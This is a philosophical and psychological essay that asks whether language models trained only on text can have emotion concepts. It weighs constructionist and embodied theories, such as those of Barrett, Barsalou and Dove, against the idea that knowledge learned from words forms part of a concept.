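# Emotion concepts learned from words alone: whether text-trained language models have them

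## Emotion words, bodily feeling and the question about language models

An emotion concept is what someone uses to sort, predict and understand cases of an emotion. Someone with the concept of fear can tell a frightened friend from an angry one, guess that the frightened friend will want to leave, and understand why she hardly slept that night. Psychologists disagree about what such a concept must contain. Constructionism, an influential family of theories, holds that people build emotion concepts largely from remembered bodily experiences. Several of its leading proponents add that the emotion word joins those experiences into one category.

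Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a hard case for this view. A model trained only on text has learned the word "fear" from an enormous amount of writing about it, but has never had a heartbeat. Whether such a model has the concept of fear, even in part, is a separate question from whether it is ever afraid.

### The constructionist account of emotion

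Common sense treats emotions such as fear and anger as distinct, fixed types of reaction, which words label afterwards. Basic-emotion theories are a scientific version of this view. They hold that evolution gave people a small set of emotions (usually fear, disgust, anger, sadness, happiness and sometimes surprise), each with its own characteristic response in body and behaviour. Constructionists reject the fixed types and argue that the mind assembles each emotion as it occurs, from general ingredients that also go into thoughts, memories and perceptions. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, credit the psychologist George Mandler with naming the approach in 1984, though they trace its ideas back to the nineteenth century and earlier.

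Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, set out the version most relevant here, in which emotion has three ingredients. The first is affect, the basic sense of feeling pleasant or unpleasant, stirred up or calm. They take affect to arise from the state of the body and to depend on interoception, the sensing of internal states such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and pain. The second is sensation from outside the body, such as sights, sounds and smells. The third is concept knowledge, what the person already knows about fear, anger and other emotions. For example, someone in a dark alley has a beating heart and sweaty palms, and sees and hears the alley. She uses what she knows about fear to make sense of her heart and palms, and as a result she is afraid.

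Lindquist and colleagues compare this to table salt, which has properties that neither sodium, a metal, nor chlorine, a gas, has alone. Likewise, an emotion is more than a bodily state with a thought attached, and changing one ingredient changes the emotion. An unpleasant feeling around dinner time can become anger at one's spouse or plain hunger, depending on the knowledge a person brings to it. The comparison is imperfect because every grain of salt has the same make-up, while constructionists insist that cases of fear vary a great deal.

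It also follows that no ingredient is an emotion by itself. West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026), in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, describe affect as necessary for an emotion but not enough to produce a specific one such as fear. Barrett and Lida have since revised part of this account. They now think the brain computes pleasantness and arousal while making sense of signals from the body and the outside world, rather than starting with affect and then categorising it. Bodily signals are essential in both versions.

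According to Lindquist and colleagues, what people know about fear includes a beating heart, a knot in the stomach, an urge to flee, and threats such as snakes, cliffs and intruders. They add that this knowledge varies from person to person, and that someone may also know that fear can involve smiling, attacking or clowns. They therefore describe the concept as a large collection of cases with no single best example.

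They argue that much of that collection is sensory. Using the concept of sadness means partly re-enacting earlier sadness, including the heaviness and tiredness and the sights and sounds that went with it. Psychologists call this partial re-enactment "simulation". In *Emotion Perception as Conceptual Synchrony*, Gendron and Barrett (2018) go further and equate the concept with the re-enactments. On their account, constructing the concept of disgust means predicting disgust, and the predictions replay past sensations and past actions that worked.

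Lindquist and colleagues also include abstract knowledge in an emotion concept, such as the knowledge that sadness is about loss. They allow that a person may learn this from her culture first and add to it later through her own losses. A child therefore draws concept knowledge from both other people and her own experience, while a model trained on text has only what other people wrote.

### Why a word might hold the concept together

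Apples look and taste alike, so a child could plausibly group them without hearing the word. Instances of anger are harder to group this way because they vary more. An angry person may scowl and shout, but may also cry, freeze or laugh, and Barrett and Lida add that anger can feel pleasant. They attribute this variation to the different purposes anger serves. Clearing an obstacle calls for different movements from punishing someone or trying to look powerful, and different movements need different support from the heart and lungs.

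Frye and Lindquist, in *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain*, cite pooled analyses of many studies that found no bodily pattern, set of actions or brain network that reliably marks out a single emotion. Some brain-imaging studies do report a signature for each emotion, but the signatures differ between studies. Two studies that used similar methods to identify surprise found sets of brain regions that shared little except the insula.

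Defenders of the older view accept that cases of anger differ, but reply that they still cluster around a prototype and that circumstances and social rules explain much of the variation. The two sides disagree about how large the variation is and what explains it, and Barrett and Lida themselves describe the science of emotion as stuck in a stalemate. Anyone who draws a conclusion about language models from constructionism therefore relies on a theory that many emotion researchers reject.

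But if the constructionists are right that nothing in the body or face unites all cases of anger, something else must lead people to treat them as one kind of thing. The psychologist William Hunt suggested in 1941 that the only element common to every emotional situation was "the use by all the subjects of a common term of report". Lindquist and colleagues take up this idea and call the word "glue". Being angry at a computer may not look or feel like being angry about an insult, but because the same word goes with both, a person stores them together in memory and later draws on either to make sense of a new case.

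They describe how this could begin in childhood. A father sees his small daughter refuse her food and throw it, and asks her why she is "mad". She now associates the word with her unpleasant feeling, what she did and how he reacted. Later she says she is "sad" because her brother took her toy, and a parent tells her that she is more likely mad, so the same word now covers two episodes with little in common.

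Experiments on other categories make the mechanism believable. Ten-month-olds who heard a single label for a set of cartoon creatures learned one category that included them all, despite differences in the creatures' heads and tails. But in 2015, Lindquist and colleagues could only predict that infants learn emotion categories this way, because nobody had tested it directly.

The argument also has a gap, because cases of fear that share no bodily pattern may still share a kind of situation or a purpose, such as protection from a threat, and that could help bind them into one category. Barrett and Lida lean this way. They hold that abstract features like goals make cases alike for the person who groups them, and they describe words as invitations to learn such categories, though they deny that one feature runs through every case of fear. For language models, it matters how much the grouping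 depends on the word and how much on the situation, because people describe frightening situations at length in writing.

### Two readings of the claim about words

The claim that emotion concepts depend on words can be read causally or constitutively. On the causal reading, words help to produce or sharpen emotion concepts without being part of them. Frye and Lindquist report an experiment on this kind of effect, in which Ogren and Sandhofer asked three-year-olds to match emotional faces to scenarios. The children did better when they heard a specific label for the emotion, but a vague label for good or bad feeling, or an irrelevant one, did not help. The label might help a child form the concept without being needed afterwards. On the constitutive reading, words are part of what makes an emotion concept what it is, because they bind together bodily instances, meaning individual occasions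 of an emotion as someone underwent them, including what they felt like. In the example of the computer and the insult, a person without the word "anger" would, on this reading, have two unpleasant episodes and no single concept covering both.

Lindquist and Gendron (2013), in *What's in a Word?*, argue that language plays a constitutive role in perceiving other people's emotions, because words anchor cases that otherwise vary too much. Their claim is about perception, and extending it to emotion concepts themselves is a further step, though the image of words as glue makes that step tempting.

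Experiments have trouble showing whether emotion words are a component of emotion perception or an outside support for it. In one study that Lindquist and colleagues describe, participants said an emotion word such as "anger" aloud thirty times, until its meaning temporarily faded, and then looked at a face. Seeing a face normally speeds up judgments about the same face a little later. Repeating the relevant emotion word interfered with that effect, but repeating an unrelated word such as "idea" did not, so tiredness cannot explain the interference. The result is good evidence that the meanings of emotion words contribute to perception as it happens. It does not show that the words are a component of perception, because removing an outside support while it was in use would interfere in a similar way.

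If words only help to produce emotion concepts, that doesn't settle whether a language model could acquire the concepts by an unusual route. But if words serve to bind together bodily instances of an emotion, a model has the words without any such instances to bind, and one could easily conclude that models lack emotion concepts altogether.

### What a text-trained model learns from

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The numbers start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens in a vast body of text and adjusts the numbers to make the predictions more accurate.

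A language model in training might receive the words "She heard footsteps behind her in the alley and her heart began to" and assign probabilities to thousands of possible next words, including "race", "pound" and "sing". The training program then looks up the actual next word, "pound", and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is about 0.7 if the probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program calculates how a small change to each of the model's numbers would affect the penalty, then adjusts the numbers to lower it. It repeats this process, usually handling many passages at once and trillions of words in all.

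To predict text well, a language model must learn how words go together. Writers describe people fleeing in fear and lashing out in anger. "Afraid that" usually introduces something that may yet happen, while "sad that" usually introduces something that already has. The model learns a word network, the web of relations among words that can be learned from how people use them in text. Researchers can find traces of this network inside the model, including emotion vectors, which are directions in its internal activity that each track one emotion. The network also includes words for bodily feelings, since writers often mention dry mouths and knotted stomachs.

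A text-trained model, meaning one trained only on text, learns about the body only from written mentions of it. It receives no signals from a heart or a gut during training, nor does it see a dark alley when it reads about one. After the first stage of training, companies usually train the model to imitate example answers, or have people and programs score what it writes, but these stages add only more text and some scores. Many current models also learn from images or sound, which gives them something like outer sensation, but a photograph of a frightened face doesn't contain what the person felt inside.

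### Words, facts, concepts and emotions

Asking whether a machine "understands" fear runs together four things that can come apart.

It is possible to use emotion words correctly, saying "angry" or "embarrassed" where a competent speaker would, while having very different concepts from that speaker's. Two-year-olds say "angry" and "happy" in daily conversation, yet when researchers ask them to put only the faces that match an angry face into a box, they also put in sad, disgusted and frightened faces. Lindquist and colleagues take this to mean that children at this age can sort faces only into pleasant and unpleasant.

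Knowing facts about emotions includes knowing that threats cause fear and that frightened people often run. A student can recite many such facts from a textbook and still be bad at telling when her friend is afraid.

Having an emotion concept means being able to sort, predict and understand cases of the emotion. Some researchers separate this ability sharply from language. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* gives the example of a baby with low blood sugar who forms a general representation of hunger from bodily and external signals, and only later learns to attach the word "hunger" to it. This order is nearly the reverse of the glue account. Hunger is a debatable example, since many researchers would not call it an emotion.

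Having an emotion is different again. The neuroscientist Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states that control behaviour, and leaves open whether the animal consciously feels anything. On this view, an octopus that inflates itself when threatened may be in an emotional state, even though it has no words. Barrett and Lida are more doubtful about simple animals. They suggest that if a fly's brain cannot form an abstract category such as protection from threat, its fear may be real only for the scientists watching it.

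The two sides therefore disagree about whether an emotion requires a concept, but neither holds that a concept is enough. Even constructionists, who tie emotions to concepts most closely, say that an emotion also needs affect. On their theory, a model could have the concept of fear without ever being afraid.

The question is now fairly narrow. Take a text-trained model that uses the word "fear" well and can state a great many facts about fear. Is what it draws on when it does so a concept of fear, part of one, or no concept of fear at all? There are three families of answer:

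- The model has no emotion concept, because an emotion word needs bodily instances to bind and the model has none.
- The model has part of an emotion concept, because what people learn about emotions through words is a real component of the concept, though not the whole of it.
- The model can have the concept outright, because competent use of the word is enough, or because a speaker can rely on deference, using a word with the meaning it has in the community while understanding it only partly.

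## The view that emotion words need bodily instances to bind

Someone who accepts the constructionist account can argue as follows that a text-trained model has no emotion concepts:

1. An emotion concept is a population of instances that its owner can partly re-enact, and the population includes bodily instances.
2. The emotion word contributes to the concept by binding those instances together.
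3. A text-trained model has no bodily instances.
4. Its emotion word therefore binds nothing of the required kind, and it has no emotion concept.

On this view, the word "fear" is empty for a language model because the model has no bodily instances of fear for the word to bind. A good deal about fear can still be inferred from how the word relates to other words.

The first two premises paraphrase what constructionists have written about people. Much of their support comes from two accounts of what a concept is, by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and by Lisa Feldman Barrett.

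### Barsalou's account of concepts as simulations

Barsalou (1999) proposed in *Perceptual symbol systems* that people think with the same brain systems they use to perceive and act. He opposed the view, then dominant in cognitive science, that the mind translates what it perceives into a separate, language-like code. He called the symbols of such a code "amodal" because they belong to none of the senses.

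Suppose a dog frightens a small girl. She attends to parts of the experience, such as the barking, the teeth and the feeling of fear, and her brain stores a record of the neural activity behind each. Attention can separate the feeling from the circumstances, which leaves a sketchy record of what Barsalou calls the experience's "hot" components. Later frights add more records, and her memory organises them into a common frame. Barsalou calls this frame, together with the re-enactments it can produce, a "simulator", and in his theory the simulator is the concept. The girl's simulator for fear might re-enact the dog on one occasion and a thunderstorm on another. These re-enactments need not be conscious, so the theory allows that a person can think about fear without mental imagery.

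The girl also stores memories of the word "scared" and links them to her simulator, so the word can later set off a re-enactment. But the word doesn't resemble fear. In Barsalou's example, printing the word "cup" in larger letters doesn't change how the cup is represented. Enlarging a stored record of seeing a cup, however, makes it represent a cup that looks larger, perhaps because the viewer has moved closer.

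He also discusses anger, which he says people know directly from perceiving that something has blocked a goal, from intense feeling, and from behaviour such as seeking revenge. Some linguists had suggested that people represent anger through metaphors, for example as hot liquid exploding from a container. Barsalou replies that someone who knew only this would be "far from having an adequate understanding of anger" and could not apply the metaphor systematically, because she would have nothing to match the liquid and the container to. A defender of the hollow view can say the same about a text-trained model, which has many metaphors for anger. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model has also learned from plain statements about blocked goals and revenge.

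Barsalou would probably respond with his more general objection to amodal symbols. He argues that they cannot all get their meaning from one another, and that unless some of them connect to something else, the system has no sense of what its computations are about. He applies this to early programs that represented each word by a list of numbers derived from the contexts where it occurs. Language models also represent words by lists of numbers. He cites evidence from Arthur Glenberg and colleagues that understanding language depends on simulating what one could do with the things described.

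Barsalou and his colleagues later gave word associations a modest role. According to *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions*, their theory holds that a word quickly activates other words that tend to occur with it, which supply superficial information about its meaning. Re-enactment usually builds up more slowly and supplies the deeper knowledge. A text-trained model would have only something like the quick system.

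In 1999 Barsalou's support was mostly theoretical. He wanted to show that a mind could do everything concepts are for, including reasoning and abstract thought, without amodal symbols, and he said that a strong empirical case was still to come. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* finds that simulation has since become central to nearly all research on grounded cognition, the approach that ties thought to perception and action. The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* reports unanimous agreement among its contributors on a definition of simulation that covers interoceptive processes. That agreement is only about what the word means. The glossary attributes the claim that concepts consist of simulations to "strong embodied views", which many researchers do not hold.

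### Barrett's account of concepts as bodily predictions

Barsalou explains how a concept could consist of re-enactments, and Barrett adds an account of their purpose. Barrett and Lida start from the problem that the brain receives signals from the eyes, ears and organs but has no direct access to their causes. A pounding heart, for example, could come from danger, a flight of stairs or strong coffee. In their view, the brain therefore reassembles parts of past events that resemble the present one, and uses them to predict what caused the signals, what to do next and what doing it will feel like. It checks these predictions against incoming signals, selects the pattern that fits best and can learn from any mismatch.

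Barrett and Lida argue that when a woman hears footsteps behind her, her brain starts preparing her to run before she feels afraid, the reverse of the order most people would give. Her brain plans the movement, along with the changes in her heart and hormones that running requires, and at the same time predicts the sensations these will cause. Her experience of fear arises from those predictions. The whole process serves allostasis, in which the brain anticipates the body's needs and prepares to meet them. Barrett and Lida side with evolutionary researchers who think that a brain's basic function is to manage an animal's energy, and that building up knowledge of the world comes second.

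This strengthens the case against language models having emotion concepts. A language model also makes predictions, but only about words. When it predicts that a character's heart will pound, it has no heart to speed up and no energy to conserve. If an emotion concept is a set of plans for running a body, the model lacks both the bodily instances needed to form the concept and a body to regulate with it.

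One possible reply is that a concept can be useful for purposes other than the one that explains its origin. Even if brains first formed the concept of fear to manage their own bodies, readers also use it to understand characters in novels. A follower of Barrett could respond that readers do this by using predictions about their own bodies. Whether they do is a question for experiments. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that Barrett's emphasis on interoception is at odds with the evidence. In his own theory, emotions are states that rewards and punishments produce and that give an animal goals to act on.

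### What a person's concept of fear contains

The items below come mostly from the list that Lindquist and colleagues give of what people know about fear.

| Part of the concept | What a person has | What a text-trained model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Racing heart, sweaty palms, knot in the stomach | Past sensations to re-enact | The sensations. It has descriptions of them. |
| Urge to flee | A movement to prepare, with bodily changes to support it | The movement and the changes. It has accounts of people fleeing. |
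| Dark alleys | Sights and sounds, from alleys or from similar places | The sights and sounds. It has descriptions of alleys. |
| Knowledge that fear concerns threat | A general fact, learned from experience or from other people | Nothing obvious. |

Many people have never been followed down a dark alley, but Barsalou says that imagination can build new simulations from parts of past experiences. Someone who has seen cats and smiles can imagine a Cheshire Cat, and someone who remembers darkness, footsteps and being startled can imagine being followed down the alley. A defender of the hollow view can therefore accept that people understand kinds of fear they have never felt, and still deny that the model does, because it has no past experiences to combine.

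Even the last row is open to dispute. Barrett and Lida describe abstract features such as threat and novelty as compressed summaries of much more detailed sensory and motor signals. If they are right, a person's grasp of threat summarizes many occasions when her body braced itself, while a model's summarizes many sentences. The person and the model might agree on every general statement about threat even though their summaries are of different things.

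### Whether a concept must include bodily instances

The argument fails if emotion concepts only usually include bodily instances, and constructionists tend to choose words that leave this open. Lindquist and colleagues write that past experiences "help constitute" knowledge of an emotion, but a part can help constitute something that would survive without it, as a player does a football team. Christine Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *Effects of Emotional and Sensorimotor Knowledge in Semantic Processing*, say that emotion concepts originate in situations "typically including" sensations from the body. According to *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*, abstract concepts on simulation theory consist "largely" of re-activated mental and emotional states and the like. West and colleagues allow that concept knowledge may come from social learning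 alone.

Barsalou's view is stricter because it identifies a concept with a simulator, so anything without a simulator has no concept. But he too allows for degrees of understanding. He says people understand a kind of thing adequately once they can simulate it "to a culturally acceptable degree", and he allows that this standard may differ between cultures.

The variety among cases of fear might also seem to count against the requirement. Birch (2023), in *Emotionless animals?*, mentions fleeing from a bear, hesitating before stepping onto a comedy stage, freezing at an email headed "Your job application…", and refreshing a news page about a disaster that may involve a friend. Wilson-Mendenhall, Barrett and Barsalou (2013), in *Situating emotional experience*, used a similar contrast in a brain-imaging study, asking participants to vividly imagine being in physical danger or being socially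 evaluated. In related work that Lindquist and colleagues describe, representing fear sometimes engaged brain networks for working out what other people think, and sometimes networks for spatial attention and planning action.

If cases of fear differ this much, probably no particular sensation is essential to the concept. But the concept may still require some sensation, just as a meal requires some food but no particular food.

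A better reason for requiring bodily instances is that something has to make the concept of fear a concept of fear rather than anger. *Metacognition and abstract concepts* points out that every theory faces this problem. Giving the mind a different inner symbol for each emotion doesn't explain why each symbol stands for the emotion it does. The explanation must lie in how thinkers apply and use the concepts. Remembered sensations could be part of it, but the paper argues that abstract concepts can draw on many resources beyond sensing and moving, as number concepts draw on a capacity to track rough quantities. The general theory of concepts therefore doesn't show that bodily instances are necessary, and a constructionist would need evidence specific to emotion to show that they are.

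### What the word contributes

Lindquist and colleagues support the premise about binding with a computer simulation of colour learning. Each simulated agent could perceive colours, sort them and name them. Agents that learned alone ended up with different colour categories. In a second version, one agent named a colour, another guessed which colour it meant, and both successes and failures changed the guesser's categories. Those agents ended up with the same categories. The result fits the idea that words coordinate categories, but every agent could see colours, so the simulation did not test what an agent could learn from words alone.

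Barrett appears to think that emotion concepts do not require words. Birch reports that in recent work she denies any necessary link between emotion and language, although her theory makes concepts necessary for emotion. He takes her to regard words as a teaching aid. An adult can point to a plastic card, a banknote, a coin and a number on a screen and call them all "money", and it is hard to see how a child would group them otherwise. Adults can teach "fear" in the same way. Treating words as a teaching aid is the causal reading of the claim about words, and it conflicts with a constitutive reading of the premise.

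Dropping the premise about binding, however, does little to strengthen the case that the model has emotion concepts. If an emotion concept consists of re-enacted instances and the model has none, it lacks the concept regardless of what words do. The claim about binding mainly explains why the model's fluency with the word doesn't make up for the missing instances. The argument depends more on the claim that the instances must be bodily.

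### Whether a written description could count as an instance

A novelist writes that a woman's mouth was dry and that she could not make herself turn round. On Barsalou's account, a human reader treats this sentence as instructions for a simulation, which she builds from her own memories of dry mouths and of standing still. The sentence therefore produces something like a bodily instance in her. A text-trained model gets the same instructions but has no such memories to build from, and the description is not itself a bodily instance.

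But an instance of fear includes much more than sensations, such as a setting, other people, a goal, an action and a result. A description can preserve all of these, including the goals that Barrett and Lida think make cases of an emotion alike. A model learns from a huge number of accounts of people who hide, run, stall or lie to avoid harm, many of which contain the word "fear" or a near synonym. The word therefore seems to bind described instances in such a model, probably far more of them than any person has lived through.

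Barsalou's analysis of anger suggests that a description conveys some parts of an emotion better than others. He treats a blocked goal as a mismatch, in which someone imagines a state she wants, expects it to come about and finds that it has not. He analyzes the concept of falsity in nearly the same way, as a mismatch between an imagined situation and the one a person sees. A text can describe such a mismatch completely. It can also name the intense feeling that comes with the mismatch, compare it to things and describe its effects, but it cannot supply the feeling itself.

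One could also argue that the model does simulate, but simulates the wrong thing. Barsalou suggests that a computer's "perceptual state" is the current state of the devices that connect it to the world. For a text-trained model, that state consists of text, and when the model continues a story about a frightened woman, it produces the kind of text it was trained on. In a loose sense, it may have a simulator for how people write about fear. That simulator might be part of a concept of fear, or only a concept of a kind of writing, depending on how much of fear the writing captures.

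### No concept, or an incomplete one

The hollow view has two versions. In the all-or-nothing version, a system without bodily instances has no emotion concepts, not even poor ones. In the graded version, its emotion concepts lack a component, and how much this matters depends on how much the component contributes in people. The graded version therefore allows that a model has a poor concept of fear.

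Most of what constructionists and their allies write fits the graded version. Lindquist and colleagues count both re-enacted sensations and abstract knowledge as parts of the concept. *Embodied language of emotions* describes the knowledge at the core of emotion as involving a series of embodied experiences, but also says that people learn it through language, social interaction and personal experience. In the later version of Barsalou's theory, word associations are superficial, which implies that they carry some information.

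In his 1999 paper, Barsalou writes that computers "should not be capable of implementing a human conceptual system", because they lack the senses and movements with which people represent concepts. But he thinks a computer could have its own conceptual system, built from stored states of its own devices, with a "distinctly nonhuman character". He argues that concepts also vary among people, since two people with normal colour vision discriminate colours slightly differently and so have slightly different simulators for yellow. They can still shop for bananas together. He denies computers the human version of a concept, which leaves open whether some other version could count as a concept of the same thing.

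The all-or-nothing version is therefore an inference from these texts. It adds the assumptions that bodily instances are required and that a concept without them is not an emotion concept at all, rather than one that differs from the human concept. Constructionists have given better reasons for the graded version, which needs neither assumption.

### Animals with feelings but no words

Animals are the reverse case, since many plausibly have affect but none has emotion words. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), Barrett asks whether animals have three ingredients for emotion: interoception that they experience as affect, emotion concepts with which they can predict and make sense of their sensations, and what she calls social reality, meaning that they share these concepts and pass them on to the next generation. A mouse plausibly has interoception but not social reality. A text-trained model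 has no interoception, but it has learned from a vast record of people sharing their emotion concepts.

Birch argues that Barrett's theory makes it likely that only humans have emotions. Barrett holds that there is no fear without the concept of fear, and that this concept is very abstract. In every case of fear, someone perceives a threat and is unpleasantly stirred up in a way that normally leads to vigilance or escape, but the cases have no sensation in common. "Normally" here refers to what a community regards as an appropriate response. Barrett grants that chimpanzees can form some abstract categories but thinks that only humans can form ones this abstract. Eliza Bliss-Moreau, another constructionist, has suggested looking for the ability in macaques and crows, and bees can pass tests that seem to require a grasp of sameness and difference. Birch doubts that such evidence helps, because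 an animal would also need to grasp social norms.

Barrett's own solution is to treat a mouse as she and Lida treat a fly, whose fear may be real only for the people watching. Birch objects that fear is something the frightened creature feels, so a mouse that feels no fear isn't afraid, whatever people say. And if people could make the mouse feel fear by judging it afraid, its feelings would depend on observers in a way that human feelings do not.

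Birch prefers to change the theory. He proposes that emotion concepts still shape what a creature feels, but that they start from real similarities among its internal states, which it recognises from the inside. He compares them to concepts of smells. No single kind of molecule makes something smell of vanilla, and very different molecules can smell alike, but things that smell of vanilla have something in common at the level of the stimulus. The similarity is disjunctive, meaning that any of several blends of molecules will do. The concept of fear might likewise cover several patterns of activity in the nervous system, which would help explain why researchers have not found a single signature for it. Other animals could then have emotion concepts without abstract thought or social norms, although a dog's might divide up its feelings differently from ours. Birch kept the proposal in the published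 version of the paper, *Emotionless animals?* (2024).

Birch writes about animals, but his amendment has a clear implication for text-trained models. In Barrett's version, cases of fear share a pattern of threats, typical responses and social expectations, all of which people write about at length. A model is better placed than a mouse to learn this pattern, though it has no sensations of its own to apply it to. In Birch's version the mouse is better placed, because several patterns can count as fear but all of them are bodily. The model would be like someone born without a sense of smell who has read that vanilla goes in custard and that people find it comforting. She could learn which things smell of vanilla, but only by relying on people who can smell them.

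Birch's amendment gives the hollow view a firmer basis than the image of words as glue, because it doesn't depend on words binding anything. But it is still a proposal. Birch thinks it improves on Barrett's theory, though he finds no compelling evidence yet for the theory itself. He is also asking what a creature needs in order to have emotions, and a concept can play a part in that only if it has the creature's own inner signals to work on. He allows that an animal without any emotion concepts could still feel good or bad. A concept used only to sort, predict and understand other people's fear may not need inner signals in the same way.

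## The view that knowledge from words is a real part of an emotion concept

On the partial view, a person's concept of fear includes both remembered bodily instances of fear and knowledge that people pass on in words. On this view, the verbal knowledge is still about fear when it is all that someone has, so a text-trained model has part of the concept. Constructionists should find the view easy to accept, because their own description of emotion concepts leaves room for it.

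### What people learn about emotions from one another

Lindquist and colleagues call the concept knowledge people get from others "semantic" and what they get from personal experience "episodic". Their example of abstract content is the knowledge that sadness is about loss. A sentence can state all of this knowledge, because it describes a sad person's relation to her surroundings and not how sadness feels. If it is part of the concept when a child learns it from her mother, it is hard to see why it should not count at all when a model learns it from a novel.

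Much of what parents teach about emotions is of this kind. In an example from Lindquist and colleagues, a parent explains that a friend hit the child because he was angry that she had taken his toy. The child didn't feel the friend's anger, but she learns what caused it and what he did because of it. Lindquist and colleagues also cite a study in which children understood emotions better at six if their parents had talked more about emotions when they were three. Parents who talk more about emotions may also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't show that the talk caused the better understanding.

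Brain damage offers more direct evidence that general knowledge is a working part of an emotion concept. People with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. In a study by Lindquist and others, these patients could still recognise scowls, wrinkled noses and wide eyes as unpleasant, but could not tell anger from disgust or fear.

It is less clear how much of the lost knowledge came from language. Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, point out that the damaged region is connected to sensory areas and may help combine information from the senses. They go further than Lindquist, a coauthor, did in her earlier work, arguing that if language helps to constitute emotion concepts, it should be a "sufficient, though not the only, way" to learn what emotions mean.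 That doesn't follow, since flour helps to constitute bread and flour alone isn't enough to make bread. But the partial view doesn't require language to be sufficient for the whole concept.

### Theories on which concepts have several kinds of content

Theories that build concepts out of bodily experience have trouble explaining ideas such as democracy and truth. The philosopher Guy Dove calls this the "symbol ungrounding problem". The older symbol grounding problem asks how symbols that connect only to one another could be about anything in the world. In *Language as a disruptive technology*, Dove (2018) asks how people whose concepts consist of stored experience could acquire concepts that go beyond it. He answers that language supplies part of what is missing.

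Barsalou's later theory, language and situated simulation, gives word associations a role, but only a quick, superficial one. Dove thinks this underestimates words. Hearing the word "dog" brings to mind something more general than hearing a bark does, so words may be especially good at the generalising that concepts require. This matters for fear, whose cases have so little in common. Abstract concepts also tend to involve complicated situations and relations, and Dove doubts that people could manage these without words. Some concepts, such as promising and cajoling, are directly about the use of language. Emotion concepts are not, but many causes of emotions involve language, such as insults and letters of dismissal.

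Dove also describes a brain-imaging study of the verb "grasp". Regions involved in action responded when people read about an instructor grasping a steering wheel or a congress grasping the state of affairs, but not when they read the stock phrase "grasping at straws". He suggests that people store the meaning of such phrases through associations with other words. If he is right, some of what people understand already depends on the kind of knowledge a language model has. The participants did not read about emotions, though, and people might process familiar expressions for anger differently.

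In their "words as social tools" theory, the psychologist Anna Borghi and her colleagues propose that people learn abstract words more through language and less through the senses than they learn concrete ones. They argue that abstract concepts therefore draw more on the brain's language areas and vary more between languages. In *A Future of Words*, Borghi (2020) describes language as a pointer and a shortcut to meaning, an inner tool for thinking, and a social tool for changing one's situation. Lindquist and colleagues, who count emotion concepts as abstract, cite the theory as close to their own view of how words support abstract concepts.

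Borghi's theory still grounds concepts in the body. In *Words have a weight* (2020), she, Dove and two colleagues describe language as a source of "inner grounding", mainly through silent speech and people's ability to think about their own thinking. *Grounding Abstractness* objects to Dove's earlier claim that learning a language creates a disembodied system, because inner speech can activate the mouth. A text-trained model can't make the mouth movements a person makes in saying "fear", but those movements carry no information about fear, so lacking them doesn't reduce what the model knows about it.

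Dove sorts theories of this family by what they take language to do, and his sorting helps to show how much of their support a text-trained model can claim:

- Language is a source of information about the world. This carries over to the model directly.
- Words organise and stabilise what people have stored from sensing and acting. This does not carry over, because the model has nothing of the sort to organise. It is also the role that the image of words as glue describes.
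- Language lets people draw on what others know. This carries over only if a model can take part in the practice of a community, which is a separate argument about deference.

Free divers show the first two roles working together. *Minds in movement* (Barrett and Stout, 2024; Louise Barrett, not the constructionist) describes a study of how divers train. Holding one's breath eventually makes the diaphragm contract, which is unpleasant and marks the limit for most beginners. Trained divers have learned from other divers that rising carbon dioxide causes the contractions and that they are not dangerous in themselves, which helps them stay calm and keep holding their breath. A fact that one person can tell another changes what the sensation means to the diver, so it seems right to count it as part of what she understands. A text-trained model can have the same fact, though it has no diaphragm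 whose contractions it could reinterpret.

In *Symbol ungrounding* (2024), Dove argues that human memory for meanings depends partly on the senses and movement and partly on learning specific to language, and that the success of language models shows how rich a source of meaning language is. In his view, language gives people access to a valuable kind of "ungrounded cognition", but does so in the context of an embodied mind. His argument therefore shows that a model's knowledge resembles one part of human knowledge, but leaves open whether that part alone amounts to a concept.

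### How word use alone gives a concept structure

*Words and Worlds Both* uses fruit to explain how language can be rich in information for a model that is given only words next to other words. "Apple" and "sweet" become related because writers often use them together. "Apple" and "peach" become related, even if they rarely appear together, because both often appear near "sweet", "juicy" and "round".

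The same method works for emotions. Suppose someone counts how often four words appear near "fear", "dread" and "anger" in a small collection of texts. The numbers here are invented:

| | heart | threat | insult | flee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fear | 8 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| dread | 6 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| anger | 7 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

A common way to compare two rows of numbers is their cosine similarity. To calculate it, we multiply the rows column by column, add up the results, and divide by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For fear and dread, the sum is 48 + 72 + 0 + 35 = 155. The lengths are about 13.96 and 11.18, which multiply to about 156.1, so the similarity is about 0.99. For fear and anger, the similarity is 90 divided by about 162.2, or about 0.55. With counts like these, 1 means the same pattern and 0 means nothing in common.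 Dividing by the lengths stops a word from seeming different merely because it is rarer.

The "heart" column records how often the word appears, not actual heartbeats. Without that column, the similarity between fear and dread remains at about 0.99, but the similarity between fear and anger falls from 0.55 to about 0.32. In this example, mentions of hearts make fear and anger look more alike, while mentions of threats and insults distinguish them. The numbers are invented, so they can't show that English works this way, but they illustrate how a word network could distinguish two emotions whose bodily descriptions overlap. Constructionists similarly say that people rely on the situation when bodily signs are ambiguous.

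Language models learn from the same sort of regularity, but they don't keep a table like this one. They also adjust the numbers for a word to the surrounding text, so "fear" in "I fear you've missed your train" gets different numbers from "fear" in a ghost story.

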